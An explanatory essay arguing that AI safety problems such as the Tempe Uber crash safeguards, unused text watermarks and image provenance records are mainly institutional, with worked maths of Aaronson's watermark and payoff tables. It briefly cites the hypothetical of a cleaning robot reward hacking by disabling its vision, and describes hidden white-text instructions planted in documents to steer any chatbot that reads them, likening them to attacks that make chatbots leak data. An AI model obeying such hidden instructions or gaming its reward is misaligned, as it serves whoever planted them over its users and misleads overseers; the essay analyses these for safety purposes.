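# AI safety problems first treated as technical that turned out to be institutional

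## What makes a safety problem institutional rather than technical?

A safety problem is technical if it persists because nobody has yet built a tool that does the job, and institutional if it persists, even where a usable tool exists, because nobody has to use the tool, the people who would pay for it stand to gain little, or nobody checks. Much AI safety work consists of building tools against particular harms, such as AI text passing as human writing or a hiring program turning down more women than men. Some of these tools work reasonably well, but the harms have persisted for institutional reasons.

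One car crash involved both a technical and an institutional problem. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency. The technical problem was in Uber's software, which detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

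The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo later simulated the crash with the brake active, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

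Fortune (2018) reported Uber's first explanation, that it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The later, more specific account was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the Volvo's brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and settled with Volvo which system would take priority. By December 2018 it was testing again with the Volvo brake on. So the obstacle was real, and Uber removed it within nine months of the crash. Neither Arizona nor the federal government had required Uber to show, before testing on public roads, how it would manage such risks.

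### Five terms

A *technical fix* is a tool or method meant to solve a problem without changing what people or organisations want or have to do. One example is a spring that closes a door when people forget to.

*Adoption* means that the parties who must use a tool for it to work are actually using it. A household that has bought a smoke alarm has adopted it only once the alarm is on the ceiling with a battery in it.

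An *incentive* is whatever makes an action benefit or harm the party that would have to take it. A landlord whose tenants pay the heating bill has little incentive to insulate the roof.

*Enforcement* means finding out whether someone has met a duty and penalizing them if they have not. A parking attendant does both by reading the meter and writing the ticket.

In a *collective-action problem*, everyone would be better off if everyone acted, but anyone who acts alone loses. When a whole concert crowd is standing, everyone would see just as well sitting down, but the first person to sit can't see the stage.

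### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

The classic defence of technical fixes, Alvin Weinberg's *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), is half a century older than the AI tools. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and coined the phrase "technological fix", argued from the number of decisions each approach requires. A social problem exists because many people separately act in ways that harm others. Solving it directly means persuading all of them to act differently, often against their immediate interest. An engineering project needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the work was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore recommended looking for inventions that make the many individual decisions unnecessary or less frequent. For example, an intrauterine device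 requires motivation only once, while the contraceptive pill requires it every day. He also cited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's observation that safer cars would cut traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully.

Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, traces the argument that engineering can solve social problems to Howard Scott, who led a movement to put engineers in charge of society. Scott told a newspaper in 1921 about passengers who kept falling from the crowded platforms of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education had not stopped the injuries. Engineers then built streetcars without platforms, so passengers could no longer fall off them.

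The main objection to technological fixes is that someone has to decide to adopt them. Weinberg reported the objection fairly, quoting critics who said that "to put a technological fix into effect requires a positive social action". Weinberg also conceded it, adding that technology would never replace social engineering and could only give it more options and more time. But the objection applies to more of the argument than Weinberg acknowledged. Streetcar passengers had no choice about the new design, but somebody at the streetcar company had to order it. In restating Nader's point, Weinberg counted the car industry's adoption of the safer car as part of the fix and assumed that it would come quickly. A technical fix usually moves a decision from many people to a few, such as from drivers to manufacturers or from passengers to a transit company. That helps when the few have a reason to decide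 well, but when they have none, the fix is delayed until they act.

Other critics objected to the effects of fixes. Johnston recounts that the philosophers Arne Naess and Alan Drengson both raised concerns: Naess thought that fixes define problems too narrowly and favour existing interests, and Drengson thought that they can hide the source of a larger problem. Weinberg partly agreed, calling such solutions "incomplete and metastable" and liable to replace one social problem with another. His essay gives no method to tell in advance which problems engineering can solve. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later tried to provide one with a short set of rules.

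### How the distinction entered AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented safety as a list of engineering problems. It concentrated on accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The researchers had good reason to focus narrowly, because most public discussion until then had been "very hypothetical and speculative", as Olah wrote in the paper's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). They wanted problems on which people could run experiments.

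They explained five such problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The robot may knock over a vase because that is the faster route (negative side effects).
- If its reward depends on finding no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask a person about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn from infrequent checks what somebody might want back (scalable oversight).
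- While experimenting with ways to mop, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It may carry habits that were harmless in an office onto a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

All five problems assume a designer who wants the robot to behave well but does not yet know how to make it do so. They do not cover a designer who knows how but has no reason to bother. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, and called research on them urgent but left it to others. The four main cases below (text watermarks, provenance records, model cards and bias audits) are closest to these related problems.

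"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" touches on incentives once, when it describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. The remedy it discusses is an agent that understands other people's interests well enough not to damage them. An economist would first ask whether a robot's owner has any reason to pay for such an agent.

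*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety with research on fair machine learning and on robots that work around people. It argues that researchers in each field presented social problems as ones their own technical methods could handle, and gained authority over those problems by doing so.

### What the incidents showed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) replied directly to the 2016 agenda by comparing three of its five problems with real incidents. For safe exploration, it used the Tempe crash. In the 2016 agenda's terms, this was a system that harmed someone while its makers were still gathering experience with it. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that a system in development is expected to fail, so what matters is what is in place to prevent harm when it does.

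Uber backed up its self-driving software with a human operator at the wheel, a ban on phone use, and a camera pointed at the operator's face. According to the NTSB, the operator was streaming a television show and spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. The camera recorded this, but managers rarely checked the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut each car's crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

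Raji and Dobbe somewhat overstated the case when they concluded that the primary cause was neglect of the safeguards rather than any fault in how they functioned. They wrote that the NTSB had named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed the company's poor risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to that culture, as contributing factors. Either better software or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. When Uber reran the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to react.

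The same paper groups Tempe with a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, for which the reading is even weaker. Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention through their handling of the steering wheel, which the NTSB found to be an ineffective way of keeping them engaged. Uber's camera recorded the necessary footage but nobody looked at it, whereas Tesla's monitor measured the wrong thing, which is at least partly a technical failure.

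Raji and Dobbe's stronger example for a wider frame is Netflix, which they used to re-examine side effects. Netflix released customers' viewing records for the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve its recommendations, and researchers then showed that outsiders could identify some of the customers. The harm to privacy was a side effect, but a better-specified objective would not have removed it, because the company gained from the release and the customers bore the risk. After a class action, Netflix cancelled its plans for another contest. Raji and Dobbe noted that US law protects video records unusually well, and they doubted that the company would have given way without that law. Their doubt can't be tested, but it fits the order of events, since the means of identifying customers had been public for years before the lawsuit and Netflix changed course after it.

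These few incidents were chosen because each matched a definition from the 2016 paper. They show that working safeguards can go unused and that a company can profit from a side effect, but they cannot support the paper's broader claim that reported causes are "hardly ever" technological malfunctions. Even so, the broader view of safety as partly institutional has gained support. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a Stanford workshop in November 2023 at which the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that safety research should combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

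### The perfect-tool standard

A safety problem is institutional to the extent that it would remain if the technical tools were perfect and free. This standard is more useful than asking whether a failure has social causes, because nearly every machine failure has both social and technical ones.

The test is to imagine that the tool does the same job without error and takes no money or effort to buy, install or run, and then to ask who would still leave it unused and how much of the harm would continue. Losses that a party suffers because the tool works still count. For example, a used-car dealer with a free device that showed customers every hidden fault would still lose sales by switching it on.

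Keeping the job fixed matters because a perfect self-driving system would need no operator, no camera and no backup brake, and on that assumption the whole Tempe crash becomes a technical problem. Taken one at a time, the safeguards come out differently:

- The driving software failed at its own job. With perfect software nothing of that failure remains, so it was technical.
- The Volvo brake looks at first like a plain case of a good tool unused. But a brake that never clashed with Uber's radars and cost nothing to integrate would probably have stayed on, as it did once the engineers had solved the conflict. By this standard the failure was more technical than it seems, though the evidence comes from after a death had changed Uber's incentives.
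- The camera was already good enough. A flawless picture would have changed nothing while nobody looked at it, so that failure was mostly institutional. Even here technique helped a little: Uber later installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away and sends the supervisor a report, which leaves less to check by hand. Somebody still has to act on the report.

Most cases are mixed in this way, which is why the standard says "to the extent that".

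Nobody can observe a perfect and free tool, so the evidence that a problem is institutional has to be indirect. If a tool became better or cheaper and its use barely rose, the obstacle was probably institutional. If use rose only when a law or a large customer made it costly to go without the tool, that also suggests an institutional obstacle. Technical and institutional obstacles also reinforce each other. A company with no reason to use a tool has little reason to fix its faults, and those faults then become a respectable argument for leaving it off. Uber's radar conflict was a real engineering problem of this kind, which Uber and Volvo resolved only after the crash.

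## Why did AI companies leave working text watermarks unused for years?

OpenAI had a working text watermark by November 2022 but did not announce a release until October 2026, mainly because its leaders feared customers would switch to a rival that didn't watermark its text. The technique also had weaknesses, but they were probably not decisive, since the watermark OpenAI eventually released shares most of them.

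A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but someone with the secret key can detect. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised an early and influential one in autumn 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he gave three uses for it: catching plagiarised essays, exposing mass-produced propaganda, and protecting people from someone who imitates their writing to incriminate them. Nearly every misuse of GPT he could think of depended on hiding GPT's part in it.

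He had considered two other ways to identify AI text, which he described in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. OpenAI could log everything its models wrote and let people search the log, but a clever user might then learn what other people had been asking. Or it could train a classifier to tell AI writing from human writing. Classifiers make mistakes (some flagged the Declaration of Independence as possibly AI text), and the task gets harder as models write more like people. OpenAI released a classifier but withdrew it in the summer of 2023 because it was unreliable.

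A watermark avoids both problems, but it "requires cooperation from model owners", according to lecture notes from MIT. Only the company running the model can add one, whereas anyone can build a classifier.

### How Aaronson's watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and replaces only the random pick. With words standing in for tokens, it has three steps:

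1. The model gives each possible next word *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*.
2. A pseudorandom function combines the secret key, the candidate word and the few words before it into a number *r<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The same inputs always give the same number, but without the key the numbers look random.
3. The software picks the word with the largest value of *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup>.

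Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 and "good" a probability of 0.4. For this key and these preceding words, the function produces 0.5 for "hot" and 0.7 for "good".

| Candidate | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| good | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.410 |

The software writes "good", even though the model gave "hot" a higher probability. Because of the exponent, a word with a smaller *p* needs an *r* closer to 1 to be chosen.

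The handicap is exactly large enough to preserve the model's probabilities. To anyone without the key, each *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup> falls below some value *x* is *x*<sup>*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. The probabilities of all the words add up to 1, so the chance that every other word falls below *x* is *x*<sup>1−*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup>. The chance that word *i* wins is therefore

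∫₀¹ *p<sub>i</sub> x*<sup>*p<sub>i</sub>*−1</sup> · *x*<sup>1−*p<sub>i</sub>*</sup> d*x* = *p<sub>i</sub>*.

Over many keys, the software still picks "hot" 60 percent of the time, so average quality does not change. The watermark does not alter a fixed original sentence, because the software would have chosen the unmarked sentence at random anyway.

However, the scheme always picks the same word when the key and the preceding words are the same, so a user who repeats a prompt may get the same answer. Aaronson's remedy was to mix in some ordinary random picks, which weakens the watermark.

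The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates *r* for each word and adds up ln(1/(1−*r*)). In unmarked text the sum averages 1 per word. Marked text scores higher because the scheme favours words with a high *r*. "Good" contributes ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20, whereas "hot" would have contributed 0.69.

The scores of marked and unmarked text separate faster when the model has more choice over each word. If every word were a choice between two equally likely candidates, marked text would average 1.5 per word. A 200-word passage would then score about 300, against 200 for unmarked text. Unmarked scores typically vary by only about 14, so the detector would almost never be wrong.

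Real prose offers less choice. After "The ball rolls down the", a model gives "hill" a probability above 99 percent, and a word that is certain to come next carries no mark. A list of prime numbers can therefore hardly carry a mark, although an essay can. If only one word in five were a toss-up, the gap over 200 words would shrink from 100 to 20, and the detector would need 25 times as much text to reach the same confidence. Aaronson proved that, in general, the number of tokens needed grows with (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how open the choice is) and α is the acceptable chance of error.

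The watermark survives light editing because the total score depends on many short runs of words. Aaronson's runs were five tokens long, so changing one token affects at most five scores. Longer runs make the pattern harder to notice, but they also make the watermark easier to remove because each edit affects more scores.

The key has to stay secret, which later became a problem. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text, but someone cheating could also keep editing until the detector no longer found the watermark, and a prankster could write something vile and add OpenAI's watermark to it. Aaronson wanted a scheme with a public key for checking and a private key for marking but did not know how to build one, though cryptographers have since proposed some.

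### How Google's SynthID-Text differs

SynthID-Text, the watermark Google put into its Gemini models, replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate words at random from the model's probabilities, and the same word can enter many times. In the soup example, "hot" would fill about 60 percent of the places. The software then pairs the candidates, scores each one with a keyed function, and keeps the higher-scoring word in each pair. It repeats this with fresh scores each round until one word is left.

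Watermarking does not reduce text quality on average because the keyed scores are unrelated to how well a word fits. Every entrant has the same chance of winning, and words to which the model assigns a higher probability have more entrants. The software draws the entrants at random, so the result can still vary even when the key and the preceding words are fixed.

*Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026), an engineer's explanation of the system, reports that Google's detector can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no. It also reports that a very large live test on Gemini found no measurable loss of quality. The signal is weaker in factual answers, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), Aaronson calls the two schemes "extremely similar".

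### What OpenAI did with its prototype

Aaronson said in a November 2022 talk that Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had built a working prototype of a text watermark. A few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal, and the hope was to include the watermark in future GPT releases. OpenAI did not release it until October 2026, almost four years later.

In April 2023, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one in a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69 percent of them believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't". The Wall Street Journal later obtained the results, which Willison (2024) quoted in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*.

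OpenAI asked users about a market in which only ChatGPT watermarked its text, so their answers don't show how many people would use ChatGPT less if every chatbot had a watermark. The summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) omits this condition and gives the finding as nearly a third of users being put off by a text detector. The answers probably also overstate the loss, since people who say they would use a product less do not always do so.

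The two surveys also had different respondents. Much of the worldwide public stood to gain from knowing which text a chatbot had written. ChatGPT's users would have had their own text marked, and only they could hurt OpenAI by leaving.

Three months later, in July 2023, OpenAI and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to develop ways for users to tell when content was AI-generated, such as watermarks. But the detailed wording covered only "audio or visual content", so OpenAI could keep the commitment without marking ChatGPT's text. The commitments also set no penalty for breaking them.

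By August 2024, OpenAI staff had debated the text watermark for about two years, according to The Decoder's account of the Journal's report. The watermark had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Internal documents described it as 99.9 percent effective, given enough text, but it is not clear what "effective" meant. Aaronson has written of more than 99.9 percent confidence that a flagged document came from ChatGPT, which is a claim about false alarms. It does not measure the share of marked documents that the detector finds, which depends heavily on their length.

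OpenAI responded to the report by confirming that the watermark existed and explaining its hesitation. The method worked well on text with small changes but not on text that had been translated or rewritten by another model, which made it "trivial" to get around. Even a low error rate would produce many errors across a large volume of text. The tool might also disproportionately harm non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to polish their writing. OpenAI said it was prioritizing audio and images because they posed a higher risk.

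Aaronson gives a different explanation in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), recalling that OpenAI's leadership was "worried mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor without a watermark. OpenAI's decision to survey users on that question supports his account, although an inventor might be expected to blame the managers rather than the invention. The two accounts are also compatible. A company can believe both that a tool is easy to evade and that it would drive customers away, and each belief makes the other more persuasive.

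Some of the customer dislike was real. When Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, John Gruber, a widely read technology blogger, called it a "perversion of writing". His *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) defended that view against critics who said he had misunderstood how models pick words. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood, and Aaronson was right about the mathematics. But a company still loses a customer who leaves for a mistaken reason.

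### The choice as a payoff table

Aaronson calls the situation a collective-action problem, which a table for two competing companies illustrates. The illustrative numbers are each company's change in profit compared with a market in which nobody marks text. The table assumes that both companies gain a little if all AI text carries a mark, because the public trusts them more, and that a company marking alone loses many customers to the other.

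| | B marks its text | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks its text** | A: +1, B: +1 | A: −3, B: +3 |
| **A does not** | A: +3, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If company B marks its text, company A earns 3 by not marking and 1 by marking. If B does not mark its text, A earns 0 by not marking and loses 3 by marking. A therefore does better without a mark whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 0, although each would have earned 1 if both had marked their text.

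OpenAI's survey supports the −3, at least in direction, but there is much less evidence for the +1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Position*, a paper on why watermarks go unused, that marking text to prevent misuse brings the developer little direct benefit. The benefits go to teachers, editors and readers, who don't pay for the mark. If the two companies would each lose 1 even when both marked their text, because some customers would use chatbots less, they would have no shared interest in marking. The problem would then be closer to pollution, where doing nothing harms outsiders.

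If marking text together would benefit both companies, they could solve the problem by agreement, provided each could check on the other. If it would not, they have no reason to agree, and somebody outside has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 5 for leaving text unmarked would make marking the better choice in either version of the table. The companies' behaviour fits the version without a joint benefit somewhat better, since they made a joint promise about sound and images but not text. Aaronson had hoped that California would require text watermarks, but its law also left text out.

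Google complicates this argument because it marked Gemini's text while its main competitors left theirs unmarked. The most likely explanation is that it tightly controlled the detector. Outsiders had to apply to use it, and Aaronson complained that Google was "stingy" with access, which left professors who suspected their students of cheating no better off. Users have little reason to switch to a competitor over a watermark that almost nobody can detect. Google therefore avoided most of the disadvantage of marking alone, but the public missed most of the benefit.

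### Was the technique too weak?

A rival explanation is that OpenAI held back its tool because it did not work well enough. The best evidence on this comes from textGrain, a later watermark that OpenAI announced on October 5, 2026, in response to a new EU requirement to mark AI output.

The watermark changes the probabilities of the model's word choices without fixing the choices themselves. Its first author, Xiang Li, gives a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带"暗号"* (Fan, 2026), an interview in a Chinese science newspaper. In the example, the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the odds are still even when averaged over all the keys. Any one key leaves some randomness in the model's choices, and the developer limits how much the watermark can remove. This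 deals with the loss of variety that Aaronson's original scheme could cause.

Rijo (2026) reported the detection rates for unedited text in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI measured these rates on psychology passages, with the detector set to a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Fan reported the results after editing, which start from a slightly lower baseline detection rate.

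| Passage | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens (about 300 words), unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Results were "substantially" worse for mathematical text, because it leaves less choice of words. The steep fall after editing is to be expected of any scheme that scores short runs of words. With Aaronson's runs of five, changing a quarter of the words at random would leave only about 24 percent of the runs intact (0.75 to the fifth power).

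Whether these rates are good enough depends on who uses them and for what. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 100 of which students copied straight from ChatGPT with the watermark intact. The detector would flag about 95 of the copied essays and about 9 of the 900 honest ones, so roughly one flagged essay in eleven would be honest. If the students who copied all replaced a quarter of the words, it would flag only 17 of their essays and the same 9 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged essays would be honest. The second result would be useless as grounds for punishment, and even the first is better treated as a reason to talk to the student. This is roughly Li's view, that a watermark is a lead to follow up and cannot settle how much of a text a person wrote.

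The technical explanation has some merit. In October 2026, OpenAI still described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Aaronson had told audiences from the start that translation or paraphrase would defeat his scheme, and he accepts a later theoretical result suggesting that no text watermark can be completely foolproof. Researchers are trying to mark a text's ideas as well as its words so that the mark survives rewording. Aaronson reports that this seems to work, though without a guarantee.

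The weakness of the technique does little to explain why OpenAI waited, though. In 2024, OpenAI objected that people could get around the watermark by translating or rewriting the text, and that false alarms would add up. Both were still true in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU by default. It did not make this the default elsewhere, although the watermark works equally well outside the EU. Business customers in any country could turn it on. OpenAI limited the detector to researchers and expert organisations it had approved, citing the risk of errors.

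Better techniques may still have made the decision easier. OpenAI said textGrain matched or beat the other methods the company tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. Progress since Kirchner's prototype is also hard to measure, because the 99.9 percent figure was reported without a passage length.

The basic method did have room to improve. In December 2026 the French developer Mistral described a watermark that uses the same family of sampling rules as Aaronson's. *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported detecting 91 to 95 percent of marked texts with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. In the university example, that rate would mean about one false accusation instead of nine. This improvement matters to anyone who has to act on a result, but it came from modifying a 2022 idea, and a company that wanted a better watermark in 2023 could have worked on one.

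Section 1's perfect-tool standard helps separate the two explanations. If the watermark had been impossible to remove, had never raised a false alarm and had cost nothing to run, the 69 percent of users who expected false accusations would have had no reason to fear them, and some of the resistance would have gone. But because the watermark would have reliably revealed the use of ChatGPT, a student who wanted to hide it would have had more reason to switch to a rival. So would an honest employee who worried that colleagues would think less of a report if they knew a chatbot had helped with it.

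The same goes for people who write in a second language. Unlike a classifier, which might mislabel their own prose as a machine's, a watermark correctly detects that ChatGPT helped them. A reader may then wrongly conclude that ChatGPT did the thinking, and only a sensible policy on what a positive result means can prevent that.

### Models that nobody has to mark

Watermarking also cannot identify text from models whose owners do not use it. The hardest case is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A watermark like Aaronson's is part of the software that picks the words, and whoever runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out.

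In 2023, Aaronson raised the possibility of burying a watermark so deeply in the model itself that nobody could remove it without retraining the model. This would help developers keep users from removing the mark, but it would not make developers include one. Some would prefer to publish their models without a mark, for the same reasons that OpenAI had.

Willison concluded that once several companies offered good models, watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage," because a determined cheat could pick a model without a watermark. He was right about the competitive disadvantage, but "ineffective" is too strong. Many people who copy AI text are not determined cheats and paste what the most familiar chatbot gives them, so watermarking the few most popular products would catch a good deal of their text. Unmarked models still make watermarking less attractive to any company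 that acts first, because it takes on all the disadvantages while the most deliberate deceivers, whom the public most wants to catch, are the first to leave.

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson thought that a cheap and reliable watermark might become standard among companies that wanted to look responsible. He compared it to robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask search engines to stay away, and which the big search engines respect. But he said that some such measures make sense only while a few companies are years ahead of everyone else, and that if this changed, they might become impossible without government regulation. His proposal met most of the requirements he set for the tool, but the leading companies did not stay years ahead of the rest.

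### Redesigning the watermark for its adopters

Liu and colleagues accept this diagnosis but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They list four barriers: the risk of losing users, the question of who may hold the detector, the ease of removing marks, and the unfairness of labelling text as AI-written when a person put real work into it. They then consider who would want a watermark and propose designs for those people.

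AI developers could themselves benefit from watermarks. Models can get worse when trained on text that earlier models wrote, and a company that secretly marked its own output could filter that text out of its training data. Users would not notice the mark, and outsiders would not need the detector. Editing weakens the mark, but this would hardly matter because well-edited text may be fit to train on anyway.

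Some users might want watermarks too. A university could have a model embed a hidden code in each summary of a restricted document, using a key that only the university held. If a summary leaked, the university could use the code to trace the source. Because the customer asks for this watermark, the company can sell it as a feature.

The most original proposal is the in-context watermark, which requires nothing from the developer. The organisers of a scientific conference hide an instruction in the papers they send out for review, for example in white text on a white page, telling any chatbot to favour words that begin with certain letters. If a reviewer breaks the rules and gives the paper to a chatbot, the review will contain unusually many of these words, which the organisers can detect because they know which letters to count. A teacher could do the same with an assignment. Liu and colleagues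 compare this to the pattern on banknotes that triggers photocopiers to block copying. They cite experiments in which the method worked well on several leading models, and better on more capable ones.

The in-context watermark depends on a chatbot obeying an instruction that its user did not write and cannot see. Attackers use hidden instructions in the same way to make chatbots leak data or misuse a person's accounts, so developers train their models to ignore them. This is a gap in the incentive argument of Liu and colleagues, who expect developers to improve the method as a side effect of making models better at following instructions. Developers who take security seriously may well make the method less effective, unless they agree with schools and conferences on a special pattern to let through. The paper suggests such agreements, but they would again require developers to cooperate.

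A larger limitation is that each redesign succeeds by serving a narrower purpose. Filtering training data helps the developer, a leak tracer helps the document's owner, and an in-context mark helps a teacher whose students paste in the whole assignment. None of them lets an ordinary reader find out whether a chatbot wrote a product review or a political comment, which was much of the reason for wanting watermarks. The people who would benefit from that are numerous and scattered, and none of them has much reason to pay for it.

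Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers favour legal mandates for this reason, but they think regulation alone will not be enough because it is slow, does not apply across borders and has little effect on models that people run at home. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both began marking text in 2026 because of an EU rule, not because anyone had found a watermark their customers wanted.

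## Why do provenance records so rarely reach viewers?

Provenance records rarely reach viewers because several companies in turn have to write, keep and display them, and most gain little by doing so. OpenAI could have switched on its text watermark without anybody's help, but a company that correctly attaches provenance records to its generated images still depends on social media platforms not to remove them. The records also have technical faults, some of them serious, but these only partly explain why so few records reach viewers.

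A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 300 participants, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The coalition calls its records Content Credentials and cannot require anyone to use them.

### How a Content Credential works

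Suppose Tom asks an image generator for a picture of his town's high street under water. Following the explainer that C2PA (2025) published, the record for Tom's picture would work like this:

1. The generator's software writes a set of statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. One of them might be that an AI model created the picture.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short string of characters worked out from the bytes of the file. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, so including the hash ties the record to this exact picture.
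3. The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with the company's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.
4. The software attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate.
5. The coalition publishes a trust list of the certificate authorities it accepts. Without the list, a forger could set up a fake authority and issue a certificate in OpenAI's name.
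6. When somebody opens the picture, a program called a validator recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on the trust list. If everything matches, the program shows the viewer the assertions.

The generator can also have a time-stamp authority confirm that the record existed at a certain moment. Without this time-stamp, the record stops being valid when its certificate expires.

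If Tom then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program writes a new record with a new hash and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", so the history grows with each edit. A program that does not support the standard may delete the record or keep the old hash, which no longer matches the picture.

When the system works as designed, a valid record proves that a signer with an accepted certificate made these statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the protected parts of the file. It does not prove that the statements are true, as C2PA itself stresses. If Tom photographed his computer screen with a camera that signs its pictures, the camera would correctly record that it had taken a photograph, even though the flood on the screen was invented. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues,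 2026) describes a more direct case, in which Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image.

A missing provenance record doesn't prove that a picture is real or fake, because most pictures never had a record and those that did can lose it in several ordinary ways.

### One picture on its way to a screen

Tom's picture passes through five stages, and at each one somebody has to act.

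The company that runs the generator must write the record. It gains a little from doing so, especially if it also trains models or runs a social network, because it can then recognise AI pictures and keep them out of its training data or feeds. But many of its customers want pictures that show no sign of AI. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes this conflict of incentives. Companies can also leave records out of some of their products. OpenAI added them to videos from its Sora app, but not to videos from the version of Sora it sold to software developers.

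Tom must then save the file in a way that keeps the record. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept it, but right-clicking the video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. Tom gains nothing by using the download button, and if he wants people to believe the flood is real, he has a reason to avoid it.

The maker of the editing program must ensure that files keep their provenance history when they are edited. It probably has the strongest commercial reason of anyone in the chain to do so, because it can sell the feature to photographers and designers who want credit for their work. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, has been one of the standard's main backers.

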